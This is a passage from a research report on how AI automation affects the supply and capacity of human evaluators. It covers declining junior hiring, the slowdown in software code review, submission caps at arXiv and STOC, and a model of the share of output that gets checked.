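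People may also use AI when they are supposed to be practising without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants told not to use AI did so anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite clearer warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

Tests with planted errors can show whether an organisation's practice programme is working. Gan and Gan suggest testing evaluators repeatedly without the checker, on new cases that include the kinds of error they would face during an outage. They also suggest testing the checker alone, which could reveal that it has become worse without anyone noticing. But small tests would miss a gradual decline. In the simulation, d′² for people in the organisation with the middle checker would fall by 0.37 in one period without practice. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound items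 measures each person's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. If everyone's d′² fell by the same amount, the organisation would have to test nearly 40 people twice for the average loss to be double its standard error.

For people who are still learning, the best-supported remedy is to change the AI tool. The tutor in the Turkish trial removed most of the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused, and companies already offer learning modes for some AI products. An employee with a deadline may still prefer the ordinary version, which gives the finished answer faster.

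Researchers still need to find out which kinds of practice keep experts' skills from declining, and how much is enough. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing them without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. Comparing the teams would show whether the tool weakens people's unaided judgement and whether the training prevents this.

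## Where new evaluators come from when entry-level work is automated

Most experienced evaluators started in junior jobs. New lawyers review contracts and new programmers write routine code, and in doing so they make and find the kinds of errors they will later have to catch in other people's work. If AI does this work, employers may stop hiring the people who would have become evaluators ten years later.

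### How routine work pays for training

Employers have a good reason not to train people. As the economist Gary Becker pointed out, an employee with generally useful skills can leave for a rival that paid nothing towards the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that professional firms solve this problem by giving juniors routine work that earns the firm money while the juniors learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. At $400 an hour, a junior who bills 2,000 hours a year brings in $800,000, which pays for the junior's salary and teaching. In return for the training, the junior accepts less than the work is worth. Catalini and colleagues likewise treat apprentices' low wages as a kind of tuition fee.

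Automation removes the income that firms earn from juniors' routine work. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 a year, including the time senior staff spend teaching, and does work worth $120,000. The firm gains $20,000 a year even if the junior later leaves. If AI takes over most of the routine work and the junior's contribution falls to $40,000, each year of training costs the firm $60,000, and a rival can still hire the junior afterward. Every firm would therefore prefer to hire experts whom another firm has trained.

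### When an apprenticeship stops being profitable

Garicano and Rayo model this bargain between an expert and an apprentice in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). The apprentice can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the expert trains them in exchange for work. AI does the simplest tasks almost for free, so an apprentice has to know more before being useful. But it may also make fully trained people more productive, which would make apprentices more valuable towards the end of their training. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Rayo describes the outcome as "a race between the two" effects.

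The result depends on what *Training in the Age of AI* calls the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.72, training apprentices is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

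A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose apprentices work unpaid, can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, and discount future income by 10% a year. To keep them from leaving early, the expert has to hold back enough knowledge that finishing the training is always worth more than quitting, so the apprentice's output can grow by only 10% a year. A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start with less knowledge, so the early work is worth less. The most profitable length is ten years, during which the apprentice's output grows by a factor of e.

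When AI raises the minimum knowledge a trainee needs to be useful, the expert has to teach more at the start and has less left to teach in exchange for the trainee's work. The table applies this to a profession where a fully trained person produces $200,000 a year.

| Trained person's output ÷ minimum useful output | Length of training | Value of the apprentice's work to the expert, in today's money |
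|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | $736,000 |
| 2 | 6.9 years | $693,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | $541,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | $304,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 year | $173,000 |

The value falls slowly at first and then quickly. If recruiting an apprentice and getting them started cost $200,000, the expert would still take one at a ratio of 1.2 but not at 1.1. The danger is that the expert stops taking apprentices at all. Until then, shorter training may even be an improvement, because in this version apprentices learn everything the expert knows and finish sooner.

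### Who learns from whom

The number of junior jobs could stay the same while the quality of training falls. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who learn the skills of whichever expert they work alongside. In the model, the best experts each pass their skills to several novices, so good practice spreads from one generation to the next.

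If AI lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, the novices they no longer need go to work for less skilled experts. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can find staff. But productivity grows more slowly from then on, because more of the next generation has learned from less skilled experts.

This happens because novices cannot pay to regain access to the best positions. These are worth so much to a novice's later career that many would pay for them, but novices have no savings, and banks won't accept future skill as security for a loan. They can offer only their work, which AI has made less valuable. In Ide's model, society therefore gets less training from its best experts than would be worth paying for.

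The result reverses if AI also lets the best experts take on much more work. An expert who used to run one project with five novices, and now runs two with three each, trains six people instead of five. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has tracked which experts today's juniors end up working for. This is worth measuring because the problem would not show up in a count of entry-level jobs.

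### When firms leave too little to learn from

Whereas Ide's novices learn from experts, those in the model by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, learn from the tasks they do. Their speed of learning depends on how many different tasks people still perform:

speed of learning = δ × (all tasks − automated tasks)

Here δ measures how much people learn from each task. Workers who have learned enough become managers and use their skill, with help from AI, to create new kinds of work.

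Cheaper AI can therefore speed up learning or slow it down. Suppose an industry has 100 tasks and automates 40, leaving 60 for people. AI then gets cheaper, and the number of automated tasks rises to 80. If skilled managers expand the total to 150 tasks, 70 remain for people, who learn faster. If less skilled managers expand it to only 110, 30 remain and people learn half as fast as they did at first. The next generation of managers will then be less skilled and create even less new work.

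When people can learn a lot from their jobs, either pattern can sustain itself. The worst version of the second is a "human-capital trap", in which machines do all the entry-level work and nobody learns. When people learn little, there is usually only one possible outcome. Afrouzi and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration, so their model can't predict which pattern a real industry will follow.

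Firms have little reason to avoid the trap. The skills are useful throughout the industry, so a firm that automates a task bears almost none of the loss when people no longer learn them. A single worker could not change the firm's decision by offering to accept lower pay, either. In the numerical examples, profits are nearly the same in both patterns, but workers are much worse off in the second. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. They argue that a tax on all uses of AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work.

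This model assumes that people learn only from tasks they perform themselves. If checking an AI's code taught a junior as much as writing code does, automation would do much less damage. The experiments with programmers and students suggest that how much a junior learns depends on how they use AI.

### Why a shortage would appear late

Gan uses two equations to separate how good evaluators are from how many there are. The first describes one person's skill:

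skill next year = share retained × skill this year + gain from doing the work

Suppose a person keeps 90% of their skill each year and gains 10 points from practice, so their skill settles at 100 points. If AI automates half of that practice and the yearly gain falls to 5 points, their skill drops to about 75 after seven years and eventually settles at 50. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out anything people learn from courses or from checking other people's work.

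The second equation describes the number of senior evaluators:

seniors next year = share who stay × seniors this year + share promoted × juniors hired L years ago

Because of the training lag, L, a cut in junior hiring does not reduce the number of seniors until the missing juniors would have qualified. The number then falls slowly, because only a small share of seniors retire each year. In Gan's illustration, 3.3% leave each year, so half of the eventual decline takes about 21 years.

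Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators and a training lag of ten years, and permanently cuts its junior hiring by 20%.

| Years after the cut | Senior evaluators |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 943 |
| 31 | 899 |
| 52 | 849 |
| Eventually | 800 |

An employer who counts only senior staff sees no decline for the first ten years. If the profession noticed the decline in year 20 and immediately resumed normal hiring, the first additional seniors would still not arrive until about year 30.

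Gan also works out when a shortage could appear if junior practice has been falling since 2022. The number of seniors would begin to fall below its previous path in about 2028 if the lag is six years, 2032 if it is ten, or 2037 if it is 15. These dates follow from the assumed lags, and Gan stresses that data ending in 2025 cannot test the prediction.

A profession that hires fewer juniors can limit the drop in seniors by promoting a larger share of its juniors. If half of a firm's juniors used to become seniors, the firm could hire 20% fewer juniors and keep the same number of seniors by promoting 62.5%. But if it had been promoting the best half, some of those it now promoted would be less able, and if AI had also taken over the work they would have practised on, they would know less too. If there are 10% fewer evaluators and each is 10% less productive, together they can do 19% less work.

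### Whether AI has reduced junior hiring

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could do or help with.

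Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. It was about 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no such gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and it was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

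By the study's current method, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between the groups of occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The firms in the sample are also larger than average.

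Gan describes a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger that compares firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. This was again because they hired more slowly, and senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. The study comes closer to measuring what happens when a firm adopts AI, but early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways. For example, they may have hired too many juniors during the pandemic.

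Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly those that people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. When they considered either AI or remote work alone, a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) went with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

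Remote work could plausibly reduce the hiring of juniors, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues. In their own research, they found that firms and regions that offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

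Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they account for remote work, and that remote work would not explain why the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The two studies also differ in that one measures the number of young people in work and the other the junior share of hiring. Remote work probably explains part of the decline up to 2025, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, years after offices reopened. No study has yet cleanly separated the effects of remote work and AI.

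Whatever caused the fall in junior hiring, people who were not hired as juniors in 2024 will not be seniors in 2034. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, firms could do a lot by bringing beginners and their supervisors together more often, but if AI is to blame, they would need another reason to hire beginners.

### What the task scores show

Gan tried to link employment more directly to execution and evaluation, using the scores for all 19,265 tasks in the US government's database. Among white-collar occupations, those with ten percentage points more execution grew by about 7% less between 2019 and 2025, after Gan accounted for how routine the work was and how much of it AI could do. The same pattern appears in every period since 2012, with no detectable break after 2022, so automation may not be the cause, although it would have a similar effect. The difference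 also comes mostly from comparing broad groups, such as office support and management, and within these groups it falls to about 1.4% and could be due to chance.

In a second test, Gan examined whether people aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy white-collar jobs had become less likely to be employed since 2022, relative to people aged 35 to 64. The test used about 185,000 responses to a US government survey and could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points. Gan found no such change.

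This result does not contradict the payroll and résumé studies. The survey question covered only people who were working or looking for work, and it recorded unemployed people under their last occupation. A graduate who never got a first programming job and became a teacher would count as an employed teacher. The test could therefore detect young programmers losing their jobs, but not the drop in hiring that the other studies found.

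Nobody has yet shown that AI is reducing the supply of evaluators. There is fairly strong evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and the effect on senior staff is still to come. Some of the missing jobs, such as those in customer service, would have produced few evaluators of technical work. But if the 19% gap lasted in occupations that do produce them, the eventual loss would be close to the one in the table of 1,000 seniors.

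### Training without the routine work

People can practise without producing anything useful. Law students argue mock trials, and the modules for reading heart traces gave doctors hundreds of cases in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues expect people to need separate time for practice once they no longer get it through paid work. Someone then has to pay for that time. In the example of the junior who costs $60,000 a year more than they produce, ten years of training would cost $600,000. Garicano suggests that competing firms could share such costs, or that governments could subsidise them, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during approved training.

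Firms could also build junior jobs around checking AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible call-centre career in which workers start by answering customers, move on to difficult cases, then evaluate the quality of the AI's work, and finally supervise the whole operation. Juniors would still do useful work, which would cover part of the cost of training them. According to the paper, it is unclear whether firms will create such careers or simply hire fewer people. In software, *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggests judging juniors by how well they recognise their own errors and gaps in knowledge when using AI.

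AI tutors might shorten the training lag. If one cut it from ten years to five, a profession that resumed normal hiring would get its first additional seniors five years sooner, though their number would still grow slowly. But the tutor in the Turkish school trial left students no better at working alone. A very good tutor might also weaken the apprenticeship bargain, because apprentices who can learn from a machine have less reason to do an expert's routine work in return for teaching. They would still need somewhere to practise on real problems.

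### Whether higher pay would solve the problem

If evaluators become scarce, their pay should rise and more people should train. AI companies already pay highly for rare expertise. Garicano cites packages of around $100 million over four years for leading AI researchers. These companies also recruit experts to grade AI output. OpenAI, for example, had experienced professionals compare work for GDPval. But these graders had learned their professions elsewhere. Higher pay can move an experienced engineer or lawyer into grading within weeks, but training a new one takes years.

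Pay in the wider economy shows little sign of a shortage of evaluators so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the changes since 2022 were in employment, not base pay. In Gan's data, average pay from 2019 to 2025 grew slightly more slowly in occupations with more evaluation. That could be because the lowest-paid workers left execution-heavy jobs, which would raise average pay there without anyone getting a raise.

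Grading fees would attract new people only if trainees expected the fees to last. Suppose someone gives up $50,000 a year for ten years to train as an evaluator, and discounts future income by 5% a year. If they then work for 30 years, they need to earn about $41,000 a year more than they otherwise would to break even, or roughly $20 an hour for full-time work. If they expect AI to take over the evaluating too after ten years, they need about $81,000 a year more, or $41 an hour. A student choosing a career in 2026 therefore has to guess what AI will be able to do in 2046. The faster AI improves, the more an employer would have to offer to make ten years of training look worthwhile.

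## What happened when output grew quickly in software and research

Evaluators take years to train, but programmers have produced more within months of getting AI tools. Several large datasets show how the extra work affected the people who had to check it. Most cover software, where companies automatically record when someone submits a change, who reviews it and what the reviewer writes.

### How much of the extra code became finished software

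In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied firms that track their engineers' work through an analytics service called Jellyfish. The data link code changes, project tasks and calendar meetings to the date when each firm adopted AI tools. Because firms adopted at different times, the economists could compare firms that had just adopted with firms that had not. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because much of the difference in timing came from legal checks, security approval and small trials, which take some firms far longer than others.

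The study's 14 November 2026 version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Yamashita (2026), writing for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports the changes 12 months after adoption. The table separates assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, from agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision. The gains from agents are in addition to any earlier gains from assistants.

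| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30.4% | +44.0% |
| Pull requests | +20.9% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | −1.5% | +13.7% |
| Finished large features | +3.4% | +18.0% |

With agents, firms produced about 19% more pull requests for every task they finished. Larger tasks could have explained this, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown when they used machine learning to predict task length in an August version of the paper. In that version, which used data up to March, they also found no statistically significant rise in finished work, and in November they still called the 13.7% rise borderline. Pull requests grew more than finished tasks partly because engineers spend only 30 to 40% of their time writing code and the rest on planning, meetings and review, where coding tools help less.

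Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much larger gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the versions made available to users, by 30%.

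Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra AI effort adds little unless people also do more. In the standard formula, if both count equally and people's contribution stays the same, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and no amount of AI could raise it by more than 26%.

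In a 2026 blog post with the same title, a reviewer of the paper was sceptical of treating software as a production line that runs from lines of code to releases, since a single commit routinely alters fifty files. The reviewer still thought the comparison useful for showing where people slow the work. Releases are also a rough measure of output because a team may put more into each one. However, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four major app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise at all. People have limited time to use apps, so the new ones may still be useful to some of them, but the extra code has had much less effect on users than on programmers.

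### Moving people into review

Before firms adopted agents, a pull request took 3.56 days on average to get through review. A year later it took 56.1% longer, or about 5.6 days. A firm receiving 100 pull requests a day would have had about 356 open at any time. With 35.7% more arriving and each open longer, it would have about 750.

Reviewers took 59.9% longer to start on a pull request and, once they had started, 58.5% longer to finish. They left 38.6% more comments on each one. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also reported that a larger share of changes needed revisions. They suggest that reviewers sent more back because AI had lowered the quality of the code programmers submitted.

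Firms responded by shifting labour from writing code to reviewing it. Using a model of how firms produce software, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. With those changes, an engineer who had spent 14 hours a week writing code and six reviewing it would now spend about 11 hours writing and 8.6 reviewing.

Two days before writing about the study, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams cope with large amounts of new code by approving it without much thought. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew the claim and wrote that the typical firm responds "by reading harder". The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so each pull request received about 6% more labour. Each was also about 6% longer, if the extra lines were spread evenly. On these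 estimates, people read more code in total but spent about as much time on each line as before. Much of the longer review time was probably waiting, for example while programmers made the changes a reviewer had asked for.

The 38.6% increase in comments per pull request may also overstate how much more people were finding, because AI wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the increase includes these, and AI had written none before, people's own comments per pull request rose by only about 6%. Keeping up that level of attention while the amount of code grew by 44% is still a considerable achievement.

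It may be hard to repeat, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer had already worked on the same body of code. Woodruff concludes that a firm's evaluation capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software, and that the firm can't simply hire more of them. Zhou and Mockus found that new engineers became productive within a year, even on a large project. But a firm whose code grows by 44% in one year may not be able to wait another year for new reviewers, especially if the engineers who could teach them are busy reviewing.

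### Approving without comment

Human review became thinner at one software company where output grew much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had several hundred engineers and did not limit their use of AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

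The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, because it also had more active developers. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If the average grew by the same proportion, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as many lines to review.

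The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these percentages into counts for every 1,000 pull requests the company used to produce.

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and left a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not review | 110 | 990 |
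| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they were still doing careful reviews. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. Output grew so fast that the number of changes nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since some changes are fine as they are. But the extra pull requests do not appear to have been mostly trivial changes that reviewers could sensibly approve quickly. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, He and colleagues found, and the share of pull requests with ten or fewer changed lines fell by nine percentage points.

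This company and the 655 firms may have responded differently because their output grew by different amounts. A firm can absorb 36% more pull requests by moving some engineers' time into review, but that is much harder when the number triples in little more than a year. The company had also set a target for merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them, but it had no target for how thoroughly people reviewed them.

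### Handing review to machines

The same company filled much of the gap with AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the share reviewed by people soon after the target. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting its system approve some changes without a person.

Other firms have been more cautious. Among the 655 firms, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Handing over review still seems common, though. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code, and 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as code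 written by people. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe their human reviewers can't keep up.

An agent that reviews its own work may miss the same faults twice. Two Danish radiologists reading the same scans caught fewer cancers together than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, and two copies of one AI model probably have much more in common than two radiologists do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers concentrated on style and paid less attention to deeper problems. It also warns that studies often contradict one another about how large AI-written pull requests are, how often people accept them, and how much work they take to review, even when the studies use the same dataset. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include.

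He and colleagues measured how many changes AI reviewed, but not how many faults it found. Testing human and AI reviewers with planted errors, as Gan and Gan suggest, would show how well each finds faults.

### What flat bug and revert counts show

Neither study found a clear drop in quality. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and their best estimate was a slight fall. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as AI use grew.

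Reverts did not jump when the share of pull requests with human comments fell by almost half, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse. They should have jumped if those comments had been the only thing stopping many obvious, serious faults. The AI reviewers may have caught some of those faults, or many of the comments may have been about style, so that losing them did little harm.

The number of failures can grow even when the failure rate is steady. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, 1,000 pull requests include 20 reverts and 3,100 include 62. Users may care more about the total than about the percentage.

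Programmers can also fix a faulty change instead of undoing it. In He and colleagues' study, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the bug fixes were for old bugs or new ones introduced by AI. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository. However, the researchers had no data on which files each fix altered, so they could not link a fix to a particular change.

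People can report or revert a fault only after they notice it. A security flaw, or a confusing design that makes later work harder, may go unnoticed for years. The number of bug reports also depends on how many people use the software. If new features attract few users, as the app marketplace data suggest may happen, programmers could add many bugs without receiving many more reports.

The revert rate is an especially poor measure of rare disasters. Suppose the share of changes that cause a serious outage doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Even if the company reverts every such change, its revert rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice among ordinary reverts.

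Woodruff also cautions that the 655 firms, which pay to analyse their engineers' work, may be more disciplined than others, and that the data do not include outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites less encouraging figures from Faros AI, a software analytics vendor, covering more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. This does not conflict much with Chen and Stratton's result, since bugs grew far less than pull requests in both datasets. Neither dataset shows how many bugs went undetected.

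### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also used their model to project software output and engineering jobs in 2031, relative to their levels before firms adopted AI. In one scenario, coding keeps getting faster while people review at their present pace. In the other, review speeds up as quickly as coding.

| Scenario for 2031 | Software output | Engineering jobs | Output per engineer |
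|---|---|---|---|
| Review stays at its present pace | +57.8% | −10.3% | 1.8 times |
| Review speeds up as fast as coding | +341.4% | −76.2% | 18.5 times |

Jobs fall in both scenarios because demand for software grows more slowly than engineers' productivity. Even without further technical progress, the model predicts that output would rise by 16.1% and engineering jobs would fall by 13.2% once firms had adjusted their staffing. So far, Chen and Stratton have found no significant effect on employment.

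These scenarios are not forecasts, because they depend on how fast coding improves and how customers respond to cheaper software, and both could change a great deal in five years. The scenarios are more useful for comparison. If review stays slow, output levels off and further improvements in coding are worth little to the firm.

In the second scenario, each remaining engineer would be responsible for 18.5 times as much software. Even better reviewers couldn't read most of it, so machines would have to do nearly all the checking. The projection counts the software that firms would produce, but the value of that software would depend on the machines catching the faults that people catch now.

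Woodruff worries that firms will try to reach the larger figure by making review look faster. They could let an AI approve more changes, or set targets for how quickly reviewers approve them. Either would shorten the time to approval, but so would better tests and smaller changes, which make the work easier to check. Managers would need to measure accuracy as well as speed to tell the difference.

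### Limiting submissions and asking more of authors

Researchers face the same problem, but a journal or conference cannot order more people to review for it. Some have tried to reduce the number of papers instead. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

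The cap did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a record at the time. One month is too short to judge the policy, and there might have been even more papers without it. But a cap on each submitter affects only those who would have posted more than two papers. It does not limit the number of submitters, and members of a group can take turns submitting.

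STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. For 2027, the programme committee limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video for each in which an author explains the work. The committee said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

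By November 2026, the conference's public list contained 1,665 submissions. Even with the new rules, a committee of the same size would therefore have about half as much time for each paper. The rules may still improve the submissions. Authors have more to lose from a careless paper when it is public and carries their names, and making a video takes time, which might deter someone with dozens of machine-written papers. The video can also help a reviewer follow the argument. But a good explanation doesn't prove that a paper is correct, and an author could read out an AI-written script.

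A group of theory faculty has tried to change authors' incentives more directly. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes their proposal that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Researchers would gain little from submitting a fourth paper just to lengthen their record. This could reduce submissions without anyone having to turn papers away, but only if enough universities adopt it.

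Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive. Now that code costs less to produce, they have less reason to be selective, and reviewers do more of the selecting. Woodruff recommends that programmers generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review their own generated code first.

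At He and colleagues' company, such measures would have had to be large. To keep human comments on 39% of pull requests, reviewers would have had to comment on about 1,210 out of every 3,100, but they managed about 650. The company could have closed the gap by giving people almost twice as much time for review, which would have left them less time to write code. It could have accepted 46% fewer pull requests and given up much of the increase it had asked for. Or it could have required programmers to submit changes that took 46% less time to review, for example by splitting them up and explaining them better. This last option would have moved work from reviewers to programmers, who had recently gained time by using AI.

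## Whether evaluation capacity can grow as fast as automated output

At the company where pull requests tripled in just over a year, people reviewed a shrinking share of them. A short formula shows how fast the share checked will fall if output keeps growing, and how much the fall would slow with training or more machine checking.

### A formula for the checked share

Gan writes the checked share, φ (phi), as

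φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG)}

G is the volume of output, such as the number of items a company produces in a year, and m is the share that machines can check without people. V is the time people have for checking. κ (kappa) is the human time needed per item, averaged over all output, so κG is the total time people would need and V ÷ (κG) is the fraction of that time they have. The "min" caps φ at 1 because nobody can check more than all of the output.

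Suppose a company produces 1,000 items a year. Machines can check 20% of them, and people have just enough time to check the rest. If output then doubles every year, after three years the company produces 8,000 items and people have an eighth of the time they need. The share of items checked falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8, or 30%. The table compares this result with the results of two improvements made at the start.

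| Years | Items produced | No improvement | Training cuts human time per item by 30% | Machines can check 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 40% | 49% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 30% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 23% | 24% | 90% |

A 30% cut in time per item would be an excellent result for a training programme. It helps a lot in the first year, but by the third it adds only four percentage points to the share of items checked. More machine checking remains much more effective because it grows with output. In the third year, about 5,600 items go unchecked with neither change, compared with 5,260 with training and 700 with more machine checking.

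The last column is slightly pessimistic because it keeps κ the same even though machines have taken over most of the items. If people no longer had to look at those items, the share needing human time would fall from 80% to 10%. People would then need an eighth as much time per item produced, and could just keep up with everything in the third year. In the fourth year they would fall behind again, and the checked share would drop to 95%.

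Gan points out that the formula describes only capacity. It leaves out how many errors the unchecked items contain and how people choose which items to check.

### How long a one-off gain lasts

Suppose a course or a new tool multiplies human capacity by a factor g. The checked share rises at first, then falls as output grows, and is back where it started once output has also grown g times. The time gained is therefore

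time gained = doubling time of output × log₂(g)

Cutting the time per item by 30% multiplies capacity by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, which is about half a doubling (log₂(1.43) is 0.51). If output doubles every year, the course delays the decline in the checked share by about six months but does not change its rate.

The table gives the time gained from several improvements. Output at the software company He and colleagues studied doubled roughly every nine months, and submissions to arXiv doubled in about two years.

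| One-off improvement | Output doubles every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less time per item | 5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 44% less reading, as in the Swedish screening trial | 8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Twice the speed | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ten times the speed | 30 months | 40 months | 80 months |

Six months can be valuable, for example if a company uses them to write better tests. But to keep up indefinitely, capacity has to double as often as output does. If output doubled every year, it would be 1,024 times as large after ten years, and a company would need its evaluators to work 1,024 times as fast or need 1,024 times as many of them. Someone who started ten years of training today would only just be finishing by then.

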